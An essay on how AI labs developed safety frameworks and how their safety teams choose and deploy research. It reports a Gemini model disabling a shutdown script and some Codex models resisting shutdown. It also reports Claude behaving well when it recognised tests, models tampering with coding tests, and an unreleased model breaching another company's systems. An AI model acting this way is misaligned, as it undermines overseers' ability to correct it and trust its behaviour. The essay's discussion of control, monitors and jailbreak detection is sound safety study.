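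Anthropic specified only the next level of danger in detail. It promised to define the tests for ASL-4 before training an ASL-3 model, and admitted that this involved some "building the airplane while flying it".

### Who wrote the RSP?

Version 1.0 of Anthropic's policy took effect on 19 September 2023, and in it Anthropic credits a framework still "being developed by Paul Christiano and ARC Evals". ARC Evals published its own introduction to the concept a week later. These documents suggest a different order from the one Amodei remembers, in which Anthropic announced its policy a month or two after Christiano announced the concept. Christiano may have presented the concept less formally earlier, but Anthropic clearly did not wait for a finished design. The two organisations worked on it at the same time, and Anthropic thanked ARC Evals for its advice.

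Amodei wrote at least one draft of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). Another co-founder thinks the RSP has had more drafts than any other document at Anthropic. A third credits the big ideas to Amodei, Christiano, two other co-founders and "so many others". Staff later changed who was accountable for the policy and revised its tone, which had seemed too technocratic and slightly adversarial. Only co-founders took part in the recorded conversation, so they could easily have left out an employee who fixed an important flaw in 2023.

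The outsiders were also fairly close to Anthropic. Christiano had worked with Dario Amodei at OpenAI and was one of the first trustees of the trust that elects some of Anthropic's directors. Karnofsky is married to Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and Dario's sister. Karnofsky joined the company full-time in January 2025 and led the work on the RSP's third version. These relationships may have made it easier to agree on a policy that could halt the company's main work. They also mean that the people who designed the policy were less independent than the term "third party" suggests.

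Amodei, the chief executive, was one of the two people who first discussed the RSP, and he had more power than almost anyone to get it approved, so it was not a grassroots project. It was not ordinary induced work either, because no existing strategy called for it and much of the design happened at another organisation. Amodei resembles the "dual-role" champions in the study of 136 corporate ventures, who both promoted and sponsored a project. Unlike Burgelman's champions, who have to persuade top management to change the strategy, he was part of top management.

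An ordinary employee would have found it hard to start such a policy alone. An engineer can build a test in her own time, but she can't commit her employer to stop training a model if the result is bad. She can only try to persuade someone who has that authority.

Employees may deserve more credit for the tests on which the policy depends. A former OpenAI employee remembers that in spring 2022, months before Amodei's conversation with Christiano, colleagues there were developing the idea of testing models for dangerous capabilities. One of them was Beth Barnes, who started ARC Evals that summer. The former employee was unsure whether the idea originally came from Anthropic. Most plausibly, staff at more than one lab were already thinking about how to test for dangerous capabilities when executives and outsiders added commitments about what a lab would do if it found them.

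### OpenAI gave the job to a team

In October 2023 OpenAI announced a Preparedness team led by Aleksander Madry, a professor on leave from MIT. Its tasks included writing a policy for developing models that might pose catastrophic risks. OpenAI (2023) published the resulting framework in beta on 18 December and called it a "living document".

OpenAI used the same basic structure as Anthropic, but it rated several kinds of danger separately, from low to critical, instead of assigning the whole model to one safety level. The commentary *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* points out that OpenAI set different thresholds for releasing a model and for training it further. OpenAI could release a model only if every risk was medium or lower after safeguards, and could continue developing it only if every risk was high or lower. A model with a high rating could therefore stay in the laboratory while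 staff worked to make it safe enough to release.

The Preparedness team ran the tests and wrote the reports. Under version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a Safety Advisory Group of senior staff oversees the process, the company's leaders make the decisions, and a committee of the board supervises them. OpenAI denies having disbanded the Preparedness team in 2026. It told Constantin that separate research leads now cover the three areas that version 2 tracks (cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement) and that all of them report to Saachi Jain, its head of safety.

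Once the team existed, writing the framework was induced work, because management had asked for it. It is less clear who persuaded OpenAI's leaders to create the team and assign it this task. OpenAI later said it wanted a guide for recognising progress in capability and planning how to respond, but it didn't say who proposed one. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), which announced version 2, OpenAI thanked internal teams, outside researchers and industry peers. An employee may well have championed the idea in 2023, but no public account identifies one.

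It is also unclear how much Anthropic's policy influenced OpenAI. OpenAI announced the team about five weeks after the RSP and published the framework three months after the RSP, which is fast enough to look like a response. But OpenAI might have produced something similar anyway, since both labs had made voluntary safety commitments to the White House in July 2023, and Karnofsky and ARC Evals had been pitching their idea that year.

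OpenAI has since acknowledged some of this influence. Its 2026 *Frontier Governance Framework* states that OpenAI's approach draws on the proposal for responsible scaling policies "first introduced by METR". This fits Amodei and Christiano's reason for using a third party, since OpenAI could adopt the idea and credit METR without endorsing a competitor's policy.

### Google DeepMind and the summit deadlines

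Google DeepMind was the third frontier lab to adopt a safety framework, according to *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the latest version. Its framework was also based on capabilities, identifying levels at which a model could cause severe harm without extra safeguards. But the first version was more tentative than Anthropic's because it described possible security measures without committing to a particular standard for each capability.

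Google DeepMind lists version 1.0 of its safety framework as published on 17 May 2024. Four days later, at an international summit in Seoul, 16 companies, including Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, promised governments that they would publish safety frameworks by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Each framework was to explain what level of risk the company would consider intolerable and how it would stay below that level.

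Google DeepMind published version 1.0 before the pledge existed, so Google's signing of the pledge can't have been the reason for writing it. But governments and companies must have been negotiating the pledge beforehand, and publishing just before the summit would have been useful to Google. The influence on version 2.0 seems clearer. Google DeepMind released it on 4 February 2025, six days before the Paris summit opened. People at the lab may have planned an update anyway, but the summit gave them a date to finish it by.

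Google DeepMind's public documents don't settle who first proposed the framework. Three senior managers, Flynn, King and Dragan (2025), signed the announcement of version 3, which they say builds on work with experts in industry, academia and government. Their signatures are weak evidence that they wrote the policy, and weaker evidence that they thought of it. By 2025 one team handled both the framework and the dangerous-capability tests, so the people who ran the tests were close to the people who decided what the results should mean. In 2024 they may have been the same people.

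Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) attributes some of its thinking to a "broader conversation" about such frameworks. Its own researchers were already part of that conversation in May 2023, when they led a paper on testing models for extreme risks with co-authors including Christiano, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark and OpenAI staff. The paper came out four months before the RSP, so the influence didn't run only from Anthropic to Google DeepMind.

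### How the idea moved between labs

All three frameworks needed the support of top management from early on, and all three drew on people outside the company. None of the public accounts traces one to an employee without a senior position or a safety mandate. But the evidence is much stronger for the RSP than for the other two:

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| First version | 19 September 2023 | 18 December 2023, as a beta | 17 May 2024 |
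| Who proposed it | Amodei and Christiano | Not public | Not public |
| Who drafted it | ARC Evals designed the concept, and Anthropic's founders and staff wrote the policy | Probably the Preparedness team, which had the task | Not public |
| Who is responsible for it | The Responsible Scaling Officer | The Safety Advisory Group oversees it, and company leaders decide | A team that also tests for dangerous capabilities, as of 2025 |
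| Outside influence it acknowledges | Christiano and ARC Evals | METR | The wider discussion of safety frameworks |
| Version in force | 3.4, from 8 July 2026 | 2, from 15 April 2025, under revision | 3.1, from 17 April 2026 |

In February, Anthropic (2026) introduced the third generation of its policy, which moved away from firm commitments to pause. Its current *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) belongs to that generation. OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting its framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) connects this with one unreleased OpenAI model that had breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and another that seemed close to the framework's critical threshold for cyberattacks. In late September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* reported that a framework for documenting the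 safety of training runs was still in progress.

The idea spread between organisations largely through people who changed jobs. Christiano and Barnes both left OpenAI for the group that developed the concept, and Karnofsky went from promoting it outside the labs to revising it inside one. Someone who has tested models at one lab can tell another which rules are practical. It is difficult to credit a single company because former colleagues kept developing the same ideas under different employers.

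Competition for staff may have helped too. Amodei writes that when candidates join Anthropic because of one of its responsible practices, he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. He says that once a few candidates have done so, other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Individual researchers could plausibly influence a lab this way without working there. But Amodei gives no figures and has an obvious interest in showing that Anthropic improves its rivals. In the co-founders' conversation he also made the process sound faster than it was, recalling that the three most prominent AI companies had such policies within a few months of the RSP's release, when Google DeepMind's took almost eight months.

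Outside organisations gave the labs a shared vocabulary and, in some cases, ready-made standards. Google DeepMind's latest framework, for example, bases its security requirements for misuse risks partly on a scale from RAND, an American research institute. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares companies' published frameworks and eventually counted twelve. Companies could copy the format but choose different thresholds and safeguards, so they had not all become equally cautious.

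Governments extended the practice to companies that had shown less interest in it, such as Meta and xAI, which had no comparable public policies when the Seoul pledge appeared. California and the European Union have since turned parts of the voluntary practice into legal requirements, roughly as Karnofsky had hoped in 2023. OpenAI (2026) published its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May to explain how it meets these requirements, and kept the Preparedness Framework as the foundation for its own, broader rules. An employee who works on a safety framework at a large lab today is therefore doing induced work, some of which the law requires of the company.

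## How do lab safety researchers choose projects now?

Safety frameworks and laws require some tests, but they leave open most of what a lab's safety researchers could investigate. The most detailed accounts of how these researchers choose projects date from 2025. Google DeepMind's staff have written the most about this. Much of the evidence on OpenAI comes from former employees, and Anthropic's teams have described their choices only in outline.

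### OpenAI's "mini-executives"

In *Reflections on OpenAI*, the engineer Calvin French-Owen (2025) calls the company "incredibly bottoms-up, especially in research". He worked there from May 2024 to June 2025 and helped launch its coding agent, Codex. When he arrived and asked about the next quarter's roadmap, colleagues told him it didn't exist, though he adds that "now it does". The head of Codex told him to think of each researcher as a "mini-executive". A few people would start something without asking permission, and a team would form around it if it looked promising.

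Anyone who wanted a problem researched therefore had to get a researcher interested in it. French-Owen noticed that a problem probably wouldn't get worked on if people considered it boring or already solved. Teams also duplicated one another's work. He saw three or four prototypes of Codex and about half a dozen software libraries for jobs such as managing queues.

Codex was more planned than this suggests. In November 2024 OpenAI set a goal of launching a coding agent in 2025, and the final product took seven weeks to build after two teams merged. Employees had a lot of freedom over how to reach the goal, but much of that freedom was delegated by management, which had set the goal.

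French-Owen found more safety work at OpenAI than its critics had led him to expect. Most of what he saw dealt with practical risks such as hate speech, self-harm, biological weapons and prompt injection, in which hidden instructions hijack a model. Some people worked on more theoretical risks, such as models seeking power, but these were not the main focus. He worked on a product and doesn't describe how the safety teams picked their projects. He calls his account a "little window" into a company that roughly tripled in size while he was there. He left before the 2026 reorganisation of its safety teams.

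A later account suggests that OpenAI could also discourage projects without forbidding them. In Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, from December 2025, a former employee describes an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff who reviewed papers and blog posts. Researchers who expected trouble publishing a result wondered why they should spend time pursuing it. This is structural context in Burgelman's sense, because publication rules influence which projects researchers start.

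OpenAI now has a blog for alignment researchers, which may reduce this effect for small projects. In the blog's introduction, *Hello World*, the researchers promise to share work they otherwise wouldn't have published, including unfinished ideas.

### Autonomy at Google DeepMind and Anthropic

Neel Nanda told 80,000 Hours in 2025 that Google DeepMind's AGI safety team has "quite a lot of autonomy" over what it works on, although it can't decide alone whether the results go into the company's Gemini models. If the team expects a problem to become serious in six or twelve months, it can start preparing immediately. Nanda thinks this matters because engineers facing a launch deadline usually fix a safety problem by adding training examples. That often works, but he doubts it would work for deception, so he wants better methods ready beforehand.

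Nanda also thinks safety researchers should welcome projects that make models more useful, provided the projects help safety more than they help general capabilities. This standard is controversial, and the essay *What just happened?* argues that "pragmatic alignment" research helped the three leading labs push towards AGI "under the banner of safety".

Most of Anthropic's safety teams have a named leader, and Arb Research lists research directions recommended by the company's alignment science team. This suggests that the company delegates the choice of projects within fairly specific areas. Jack Lindsey gave the clearest description of one team's approach when he compared it with DeepMind's for a 2025 article by Nanda's team. His group of five starts with an interesting question or an odd behaviour and tries every available tool until it understands what is happening. It uses measurable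 tasks mainly to check its conclusions, and Lindsey is wary of letting them steer the research.

Researchers still sometimes choose a question because they need the answer for a model release. Before Anthropic launched Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, its existing alignment tests unexpectedly found no misaligned behaviour. Sonnet had become much better at recognising tests and was choosing the most ethical action to pass them. Lindsey's team compared the model's internal activity on prompts that implied a test with its activity on prompts that implied a real user. When they subtracted the difference while the model ran, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. The subtraction itself could have caused some of that behaviour. Nanda's team doubts this but thinks it is important to check.

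### How DeepMind's interpretability team changed direction

The Sonnet case influenced Nanda because such a simple method had worked. His team had been trying to reverse-engineer neural networks almost completely, and it spent most of 2024 on a much more complex tool, the sparse autoencoder (SAE). An SAE is a second network that describes a model's internal activity using a few features from a very large set. Researchers hoped each feature would match a concept people could understand.

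The team measured progress by how accurately a small number of features could reproduce the original activity. The scores improved, but nobody knew what a given score meant for safety. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) admits he didn't learn much in the first half of 2024. The research became more informative when the team started asking what it could do with SAEs.

One practical use would be to detect harmful requests from users. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2025), mostly members of Nanda's team, trained detectors on about 4,000 prompts, some disguised by jailbreaks. They tested the detectors on nearly as many prompts from other sources, with jailbreaks absent from the training set. They expected a detector built from a few SAE features to handle the unfamiliar prompts well, because it would have less opportunity to learn irrelevant quirks. They compared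 it with a linear probe, which reads the model's raw activity.

The probe was nearly perfect, even on unfamiliar prompts. A detector using one SAE feature couldn't fit even the training examples. With about 20 features it could, but it did clearly worse than the probe on the unfamiliar prompts. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half of the gap. The SAEs helped the researchers notice misleading formatting differences between their datasets, but *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) found that simpler methods could spot such problems about as well.

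Smith and colleagues found their result disheartening, but they didn't think it justified a change of direction by itself. Other researchers had also found SAEs disappointing for steering models and for removing knowledge from them. The team reasoned that if SAEs were a big advance, it shouldn't be so hard to find tasks on which they beat simple methods. In March 2025 it announced that it was giving basic SAE research a lower priority. It kept using SAEs to explore surprising behaviour, for which they work fairly well.

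Around the start of December, Nanda and colleagues (2025) announced a broader shift towards solving specific safety problems in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. They were disappointed by their own and others' progress in ambitious interpretability. Most existing techniques also worked poorly on the behaviours that now seemed important, which involve large models acting over many steps. Meanwhile, models had become capable enough for researchers to study dangers that had previously been theoretical.

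Later evidence supports the team's decision about SAEs. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, a 2026 conference paper, describes a test on artificial data with known features. Three of four leading SAE designs found only 7–9% of those features, while accounting for about 71% of the variation in the data. An SAE can therefore reproduce data well while missing nearly all of its true features.

### Who made the decision?

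Nanda and colleagues write that they have "a lot of autonomy" to pursue long-term impact, and they deny that they had to prove themselves useful to the company. Nobody describes an order from Google's executives. This is a strong example of delegated choice because DeepMind funded a team to reverse-engineer networks, and the team concluded that its skills would do more good elsewhere. Its members don't claim that what they now propose is still mechanistic interpretability, the usual name for such reverse-engineering.

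Management still influenced the decision. Rohin Shah, Nanda's manager, co-wrote the March results, and the team thanks him for many long discussions and for "being right about many of these points well before we were". If Shah could persuade the team, he had no need to overrule it. The new direction also suits a company that wants safety research it can use, and the only evidence that the team chose freely comes from the team itself.

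If Shah was right earlier, an order from him might have saved the team some months. But the researchers might then not have run the comparison that persuaded them and informed the rest of the field.

Individual researchers may also have less freedom than their team does. Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that they disagree with one another about how much open-ended research to keep. Anyone on the team who still wants to reverse-engineer whole networks now has to justify it to a leader who publicly doubts that it will work.

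### How the team judges a project

The team doesn't reason through every project from first principles, but it does think about strategy from time to time. Nanda describes four questions that narrow the options:

1. Could the work help the arrival of AGI go well?
2. Is it on the critical path, meaning that a good outcome depends on it?
3. Are interpretability researchers especially well placed to do it?
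4. Can they study it on today's models?

A project also needs a "North Star", the larger aim it serves, and a "proxy task" that gives measurable feedback. If the aim is to stop future models from recognising tests, for example, the proxy task could be to stop a current model from doing so. The team asks whether success on the task would convince them that they had made progress towards the aim. Some tasks fail this check. A lie detector could score well by catching only models that openly write "I should lie now" and still miss strategic deception.

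Researchers may still follow their curiosity, but usually for a limited time. The team tries to find out within two weeks whether a direction is working and drops it if it shows no promise. Anyone who wants more time should set a new limit and extend only once.

They also try the simplest methods first. In one experiment, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that was going to shut it down before it had finished a set of maths problems. The researchers read its written reasoning and found that it was confused about whether to finish the problems or allow the shutdown. When they told it that shutdown took absolute precedence, it always complied, so they didn't need to do a more laborious study of its internals. Confusion may not explain every model's resistance, because another research group, Palisade, found that some of OpenAI's Codex models still occasionally resisted after the same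 clarification.

The two-week limit is the most debatable of these rules. One critic, commenting on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, objected that researchers can rarely predict the practical value of the most important discoveries, and asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin trying. The team concedes that this might be right and wants part of the field to do open-ended research, but it expects too many researchers to choose such work anyway because they enjoy it.

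The disagreement depends largely on how valuable slow discoveries are. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a researcher works 48 weeks a year and that one direction in ten is good. Half of the good ones show promise within two weeks, and half take twelve. If she spends two weeks on each direction, she can try 24 a year and expects to find 1.2 good ones, all fast. If she spends twelve weeks on each, she can try four and expects to find 0.4, half of them slow. Spending twelve weeks is better only if a slow discovery is worth more than five times as much as a fast one. People who favour open-ended science often believe the best discoveries are worth far more than that.

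A team's record should also affect how long its members can explore. Nanda and colleagues consider Lindsey's group unusually successful at exploratory research and think it can justify looser time limits, though they don't expect that most other researchers can.

### Which topics get the most papers?

If researchers favour some problems, the labs' publications ought to show it. Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024), in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, sorted 80 papers that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published between January 2022 and July 2024:

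| Topic | Papers |
|---|---|
| Improving human feedback, especially on outputs that people struggle to judge | 31 |
| Interpretability | 19 |
| Robustness to unusual inputs | 10 |
| Tests for dangerous capabilities | 9 |
| Power-seeking | 3 |
| Honesty | 3 |
| Safety by design, for example through formal proofs | 2 |
| Unlearning dangerous knowledge | 2 |
| Deliberately creating misaligned models in order to study them | 1 |
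| Risks from interactions between AI systems | 0 |
| Control of models that may be untrustworthy | 0 |

The top two topics accounted for nearly two-thirds of the papers. Delaney and colleagues also considered whether companies would gain reputation, regulatory approval or a more useful product from researching each topic. They predicted that three topics would stay neglected without outside help: safety by design, interactions between AI systems, and deliberately misaligned models.

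The prediction about misaligned models seems to have been wrong. By 2025 Anthropic's researchers had trained a model with a hidden goal for other teams to find, and Arb Research lists another of their projects that used "a diverse suite of dishonest models". Interactions between AI systems may still have been neglected, since none of the 14 publications that Arb Research lists for Google DeepMind in 2025 was mainly about such interactions, judging by their titles.

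Work on control grew quickly after its score of zero, and by 2025 Anthropic and Google DeepMind had teams working on it. Shah told Wiblin that the outside research most useful to DeepMind had probably been the control work by Redwood Research, a non-profit. DeepMind had always planned to monitor its models, but Redwood distinguished clearly between trusted and untrusted models and showed how to compare ways of supervising them. Shah expects DeepMind to rely on arguments like these to make the case that Gemini is safe from misalignment. So outsiders had developed an important idea that the labs' own researchers had published little or nothing about.

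*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) reports another count, which included harms that appear after a model's release. It covered 1,178 safety and reliability papers published by five companies and six American universities between January 2020 and March 2025. The companies increasingly concentrated on alignment and on testing models before release. Only 4% of their papers dealt with high-stakes matters such as persuasion, misinformation, or medical and financial uses.

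Strauss and colleagues blame commercial incentives for much of this gap. But the share at universities, which have no chatbot business to protect, was only 6%. Academics often lack data on how people use the products, as the study also emphasises, and perhaps researchers at both labs and universities find these subjects less attractive.

### Why papers are a poor guide to the work

These counts don't show who chose each project. Work on better human feedback interests researchers and improves products, so it could lead because researchers chose it, because they were assigned to it, or both. The 2024 count also left out some kinds of safety work by design, including protecting models from theft.

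Secrecy distorts the numbers further. Delaney and colleagues point out that interpretability research is relatively easy to publish, while some robustness research could help attackers. Companies may also withhold methods that would help competitors. The policy researcher Miles Brundage wrote in *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next* (2024) that some limits on publishing were reasonable but that OpenAI's had become too much for him.

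Unpublished work may explain why the paper counts conflict with what French-Owen saw at OpenAI. Judging by their papers, the companies look uninterested in harms to ordinary users, but he found OpenAI's staff working mainly on practical risks. He also reported that OpenAI didn't publish most of its safety work. If he was right, counting papers could suggest nearly the opposite of what safety staff actually work on.

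Even published research can be hard to find. The DeepMind researcher Arthur Conmy complained in the comments on Stein-Perlman (2024), in *IAPS*, that the 2024 count had missed about half of his interpretability team's output. One of the people who made the count replied that they had included only papers that the companies' websites linked to or whose titles contained certain keywords. Arb Research admits that its own review has a similar problem and mostly captures "legible work on legible problems", meaning subjects people can already write a paper about.

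Small teams that publish a lot therefore look larger than they are. Nanda's team had about eight people in 2025, but five of DeepMind's 14 publications on Arb Research's list had lead authors from that team. An engineer who spent the year building a monitor for Gemini might not appear on the list.

### Do researchers avoid unglamorous work?

Better evidence about researchers' preferences comes from the people who manage them. Nanda and colleagues see a "strong bias" among interpretability researchers, including themselves, towards exciting and intellectually satisfying techniques. That matches French-Owen's impression that boring problems at OpenAI didn't get solved.

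Shah told Wiblin in December 2025 that his team had moved towards implementation over the past year or two. It already had plenty of ideas, and increasingly needed people who would "do the obvious thing and land it" instead of looking for the ideal solution and writing "a cool research paper about it". Software engineering had become more important relative to machine-learning research, he said, although judgement about research still mattered.

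But Shah was answering a question about which jobs were hardest to fill. If most safety researchers were happy to do this work, he would presumably have had less trouble finding people for it. A shortage of suitable engineers could also explain the difficulty, so his answer is only modest evidence that researchers prefer novel work. It does show that a safety team can do a lot of implementation even if many researchers would rather write papers.

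Managers can get dull work done by hiring people who like it, without taking projects away from anyone else. Nanda told 80,000 Hours that DeepMind's AGI safety team had started a small engineering group to speed up everyone's research. He considers it very effective, and its engineers don't need to know much about machine learning. A lab will readily hire for dull work when its current models or researchers obviously need it, and interesting work on future dangers attracts volunteers. Dull work on future dangers is probably the most likely to go undone, because it neither meets an obvious current need nor attracts volunteers.

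## How does a safety technique get into a released model?

Google DeepMind's safety researchers can start work on a problem as soon as they expect it to matter, with little more than their team's agreement and some compute. Getting the result into a production model is "a lot harder", Nanda told 80,000 Hours. For that, the team needs cooperation from the people who train the model, the people who run it for customers, and the people who are responsible for its cost and speed. None of them asked for the technique, and it could make their work harder.

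### Useful work that nobody opposes

Nanda used to think that companies, like the stock market, offer few easy gains that someone hasn't already taken. On this view, if a safety measure would make the company money, someone was probably already building it, and if it wouldn't, nobody would let it happen. A safety team would therefore have very little to add.

Nanda now thinks this was badly wrong, because companies "are not efficient markets internally". Many people in finance work full time looking for mispriced assets, but hardly anyone at a large company has the job of looking across the organisation for missed improvements, least of all to safety. Executives delegate decisions to busy people, each of whom has something in particular to protect. Machine-learning engineers also tend to work on problems they can see today, because predictions about future ones are so often wrong. Nanda finds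 that reasonable in many contexts, but safety problems can be subtle and slow to fix, so someone has to start on them early.

Many changes that nobody minds, and that some people would welcome, therefore happen very late or never unless a safety team pushes for them. Burgelman described ventures that received too little funding even though no executive disliked them. Nanda's cases seem milder and probably more common, because nobody with a budget has considered the project.

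If Nanda is right, a project can be good for the business and still depend on one employee's initiative. That weakens the objection that safety researchers shouldn't bother with commercially useful work because the company would do it anyway. But Nanda runs a team that exists to find such projects, and he gives no count of them, so it is hard to say how many a lab leaves undone.

### Four tests for a technique

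Nanda learned what decision-makers look for after his group set up a small team, run by Arthur Conmy, to adapt interpretability tools for the models that Google's customers use. He describes four tests:

1. Effectiveness: does the technique solve the problem, and do the decision-makers care about that problem?
2. Side effects: how much does it damage the model's performance on everything else?
3. Running cost: how much does it add to the cost of each answer?
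4. Implementation cost: how much work is it to build in, and how many teams does that work affect?

Academic researchers often miss the side effects of safety techniques, according to Nanda. A monitor that catches 95% of requests for help with cybercrime and wrongly flags 1% of ordinary requests would look respectable in a paper. But if 100 of every million requests are criminal, it would catch 95 of them and flag about 10,000 harmless ones, or roughly 105 for each criminal request caught. The false-alarm rate would have to fall to 0.01% to make that ratio about one to one. A researcher who tests the monitor on equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts may never notice the problem.

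Some safety techniques cost much more to run than others. Adding examples to the training data adds almost nothing to the cost of running the finished model, while having a second large model read every request is very expensive.

The test people most often forget is how much work a technique takes to implement. Nanda explains this with a variation on Golden Gate Claude, a version of Anthropic's model that kept bringing up the Golden Gate Bridge after researchers used a sparse autoencoder to amplify that concept inside it. Suppose Google's researchers found a "be ethical" concept in Gemini and wanted to amplify it permanently, making a "Golden Rule Gemini". This would add very little computation, but someone would have to insert a new step into a long sequence of matrix multiplications that the engineers who serve Gemini have tuned to run as fast as possible. Other teams that use the same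 code would then have to check whether the new step breaks anything of theirs, which takes time they would rather spend on something else.

A classifier that only reads the model's output can be separate from all this. The table compares the two. Nanda compares the effort of implementing them, and most of the other entries are inferences from how the techniques work.

| Test | Classifier that reads the output | "Be ethical" concept turned up inside the model |
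|---|---|---|
| Effectiveness | Can block a harmful answer but doesn't change the model's behaviour | Could improve behaviour in situations no filter covers, if it works |
| Side effects | False alarms on ordinary requests | Could alter any answer, including harmless ones |
| Running cost | Depends on the classifier's size, since it reads every answer | Almost none |
| Implementation cost | Fairly low, as a separate program | High, because many teams share the code |

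So the technique that needs less compute may still be much harder to adopt. A new architecture would be even harder, because the pretraining teams and nearly everyone else would have to change what they do.

These tests are sensible for a company, but they favour safeguards that developers can add to a finished model, such as the classifiers Anthropic uses to screen requests and answers. Such safeguards work better against misuse, where a harmful request or answer usually appears in the text, than against deception, because a deceptive answer can look normal.

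### Allies and finished code

Nanda advises finding common ground between what colleagues care about today and what will matter for safety later. He thinks people who want the technique for other reasons are worth recruiting, even if their version isn't very relevant to safety.

His example is a monitor that reads a model's written reasoning for signs of reward hacking. A coding model that tampers with the tests instead of fixing the program annoys users, so product engineers have their own reasons to want the monitor. Once it is running, the lab has data on how well it works, the infrastructure to support it, and a chance to make it cheaper to run. A safety researcher who later wants to look for sabotage can ask for an addition to the existing monitor, which is much easier to get than a new component.

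He also advises researchers to arrive with finished code. At a software company, this means submitting a pull request, a proposed change that a colleague can inspect and accept. That is a much smaller favour than asking a busy engineer to spend weeks on "this thing that I promise is a really good idea".

Both kinds of advice have limits. Allies who want a monitor for the product's sake may lose interest once the model stops tampering with tests. Finished code may also be less of an advantage than it was in 2025, when Nanda gave this advice. AI agents have made code much easier to write, so an engineer with an unplanned project can more easily bring a working version, but reviewers also have more code from everyone else to read.

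Nanda thinks people outside the labs should aim to convince a lab's safety team that an idea is worth the team's time, and leave it to that team to gather the evidence needed for a release. The team knows which tests its colleagues trust, including some that are not public, and can work with the models directly. He recommends talking to lab staff throughout a project, as Redwood Research and METR do, and approaching recent hires, who have more time than their managers and can pass a promising idea along.

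### A model with a hundred requirements

Rohin Shah told Wiblin that adoption is slow because a lab has to produce a single set of weights, running on a single system, that meets perhaps 100 requirements at once. These include following instructions, behaving safely, speaking many languages and answering quickly. A change that improves one can damage others in ways nobody anticipated.

Small risks to many requirements add up. If a change to the weights had a 1% chance of damaging each of 100 requirements, independently, the chance of damaging none of them would be only 37% (0.99^100). For a filter outside the model that could affect only five requirements, with the same 1% risk to each, the chance of damaging none would be 95%. Real requirements are not independent, but the example shows why a careful engineer might resist even a good change to the weights.

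When DeepMind finds a safety problem in a model already in use, it therefore mostly adjusts filters around the model. It can aim these filters at particular prompts, but they can't solve everything. Shah says the company can make only a few safety improvements at a time because each takes so long.

This is why he tells outsiders to think of AI companies as apathetic rather than hostile. He says this is a simplification, because the companies do care, but he thinks it predicts their behaviour better. Unlike a hostile company, which would resist a harmless safety improvement, an apathetic one will accept it if somebody explains exactly what to do and why it won't hurt any of the other requirements. Outsiders who assume hostility may spend their effort accusing the company instead of writing that explanation.

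Shah has a stake in this view because he works for one of the companies, but the view fits how Redwood's research on control was adopted. Redwood presented its first paper on AI control at a conference in July 2024, and a little over two years later Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) had a section on the subject among its safeguards. Redwood needed a framework that Google's own researchers found useful, but it didn't need to defeat anyone at Google.

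The apathy model works less well for expensive requests. A company that would have to delay a launch by six months, or give up a cheaper way of running its models, has a reason to refuse that a clearer explanation won't remove. Outsiders who want changes like these probably need law, publicity or customers on their side.

### Can technical staff steer a company?

Getting code accepted is also different from influencing company decisions. Beth Barnes, who founded METR, doubts that technical staff can do much to influence those decisions. The 80,000 Hours host relayed her view that many machine-learning researchers join labs hoping to influence management, but that this takes a specialised skill, because someone has to talk to everyone involved and build a consensus. Researchers spend most of their time on research, and may not be good at this anyway.

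Nanda partly agrees. He has met people who think that joining a lab because they care about safety will be enough to make things go well, and he tells them to have a plan. They could become very good at navigating the organisation, or become a neutral technical adviser whom decision-makers trust, as he thinks Shah has done at DeepMind. Such an adviser has to say when a fear is exaggerated so that people will listen when one is justified.

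But Nanda also says that most people who improve safety at DeepMind do neither. A few senior people deal with the rest of the company, and the others strengthen the case for a technique by showing that it works, making it cheaper or writing the code. So in his view, a researcher can influence a release without meeting the executive who approves it.

This only partly answers Barnes. If a few senior people do the arguing, the rest of the team depends on their judgement and their standing in the company. *Reasons for and against working on technical AI safety*, a post by someone about to join a lab's safety team, similarly says that it is a manager's job to convince the relevant people that the team's work matters, but that researchers can't always rely on this. Teams also compete for resources and for the ability to ship their work. The post's author expected that changing a team's views on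 safety would be possible, but that changing the whole organisation's would be much harder.

### Getting attention, and what it costs

Management scholars have studied these tactics for decades under the name "issue selling." Executives can attend to only a few issues at once, and Dutton and Ashford (1993), in *Selling Issues to Top Management*, described how middle managers compete for that attention by deciding how to frame an issue, whether to bundle it with others, whom to recruit and whether to raise it publicly. They also expected sellers to consider how a failed attempt would affect their own reputations.

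Dutton, Ashford and colleagues (2001), in *Moves That Matter*, then collected 82 accounts of issue selling from managers at a hospital. The managers' tactics fell into three groups:

- Packaging: presenting an issue as a business case, tying it to goals the organisation already values, or breaking it into small steps.
- Involvement: bringing in colleagues, superiors or outsiders at the right stage.
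- Timing: persisting, and choosing a moment when people are ready to listen.

To use these tactics well, managers had to know who had influence, what their colleagues regarded as proper behaviour, and what the organisation was trying to achieve. That supports Barnes, because a researcher who rarely leaves the cluster is unlikely to learn much of this.

Nanda's advice fits these categories closely. Finding common ground with the product and proposing a small variation on an existing monitor are both forms of packaging. Building a coalition is a form of involvement, and having a technique ready before a problem becomes urgent is partly a matter of timing. The hospital study relied on managers' own explanations of what had worked, so it can't show that these tactics cause success.

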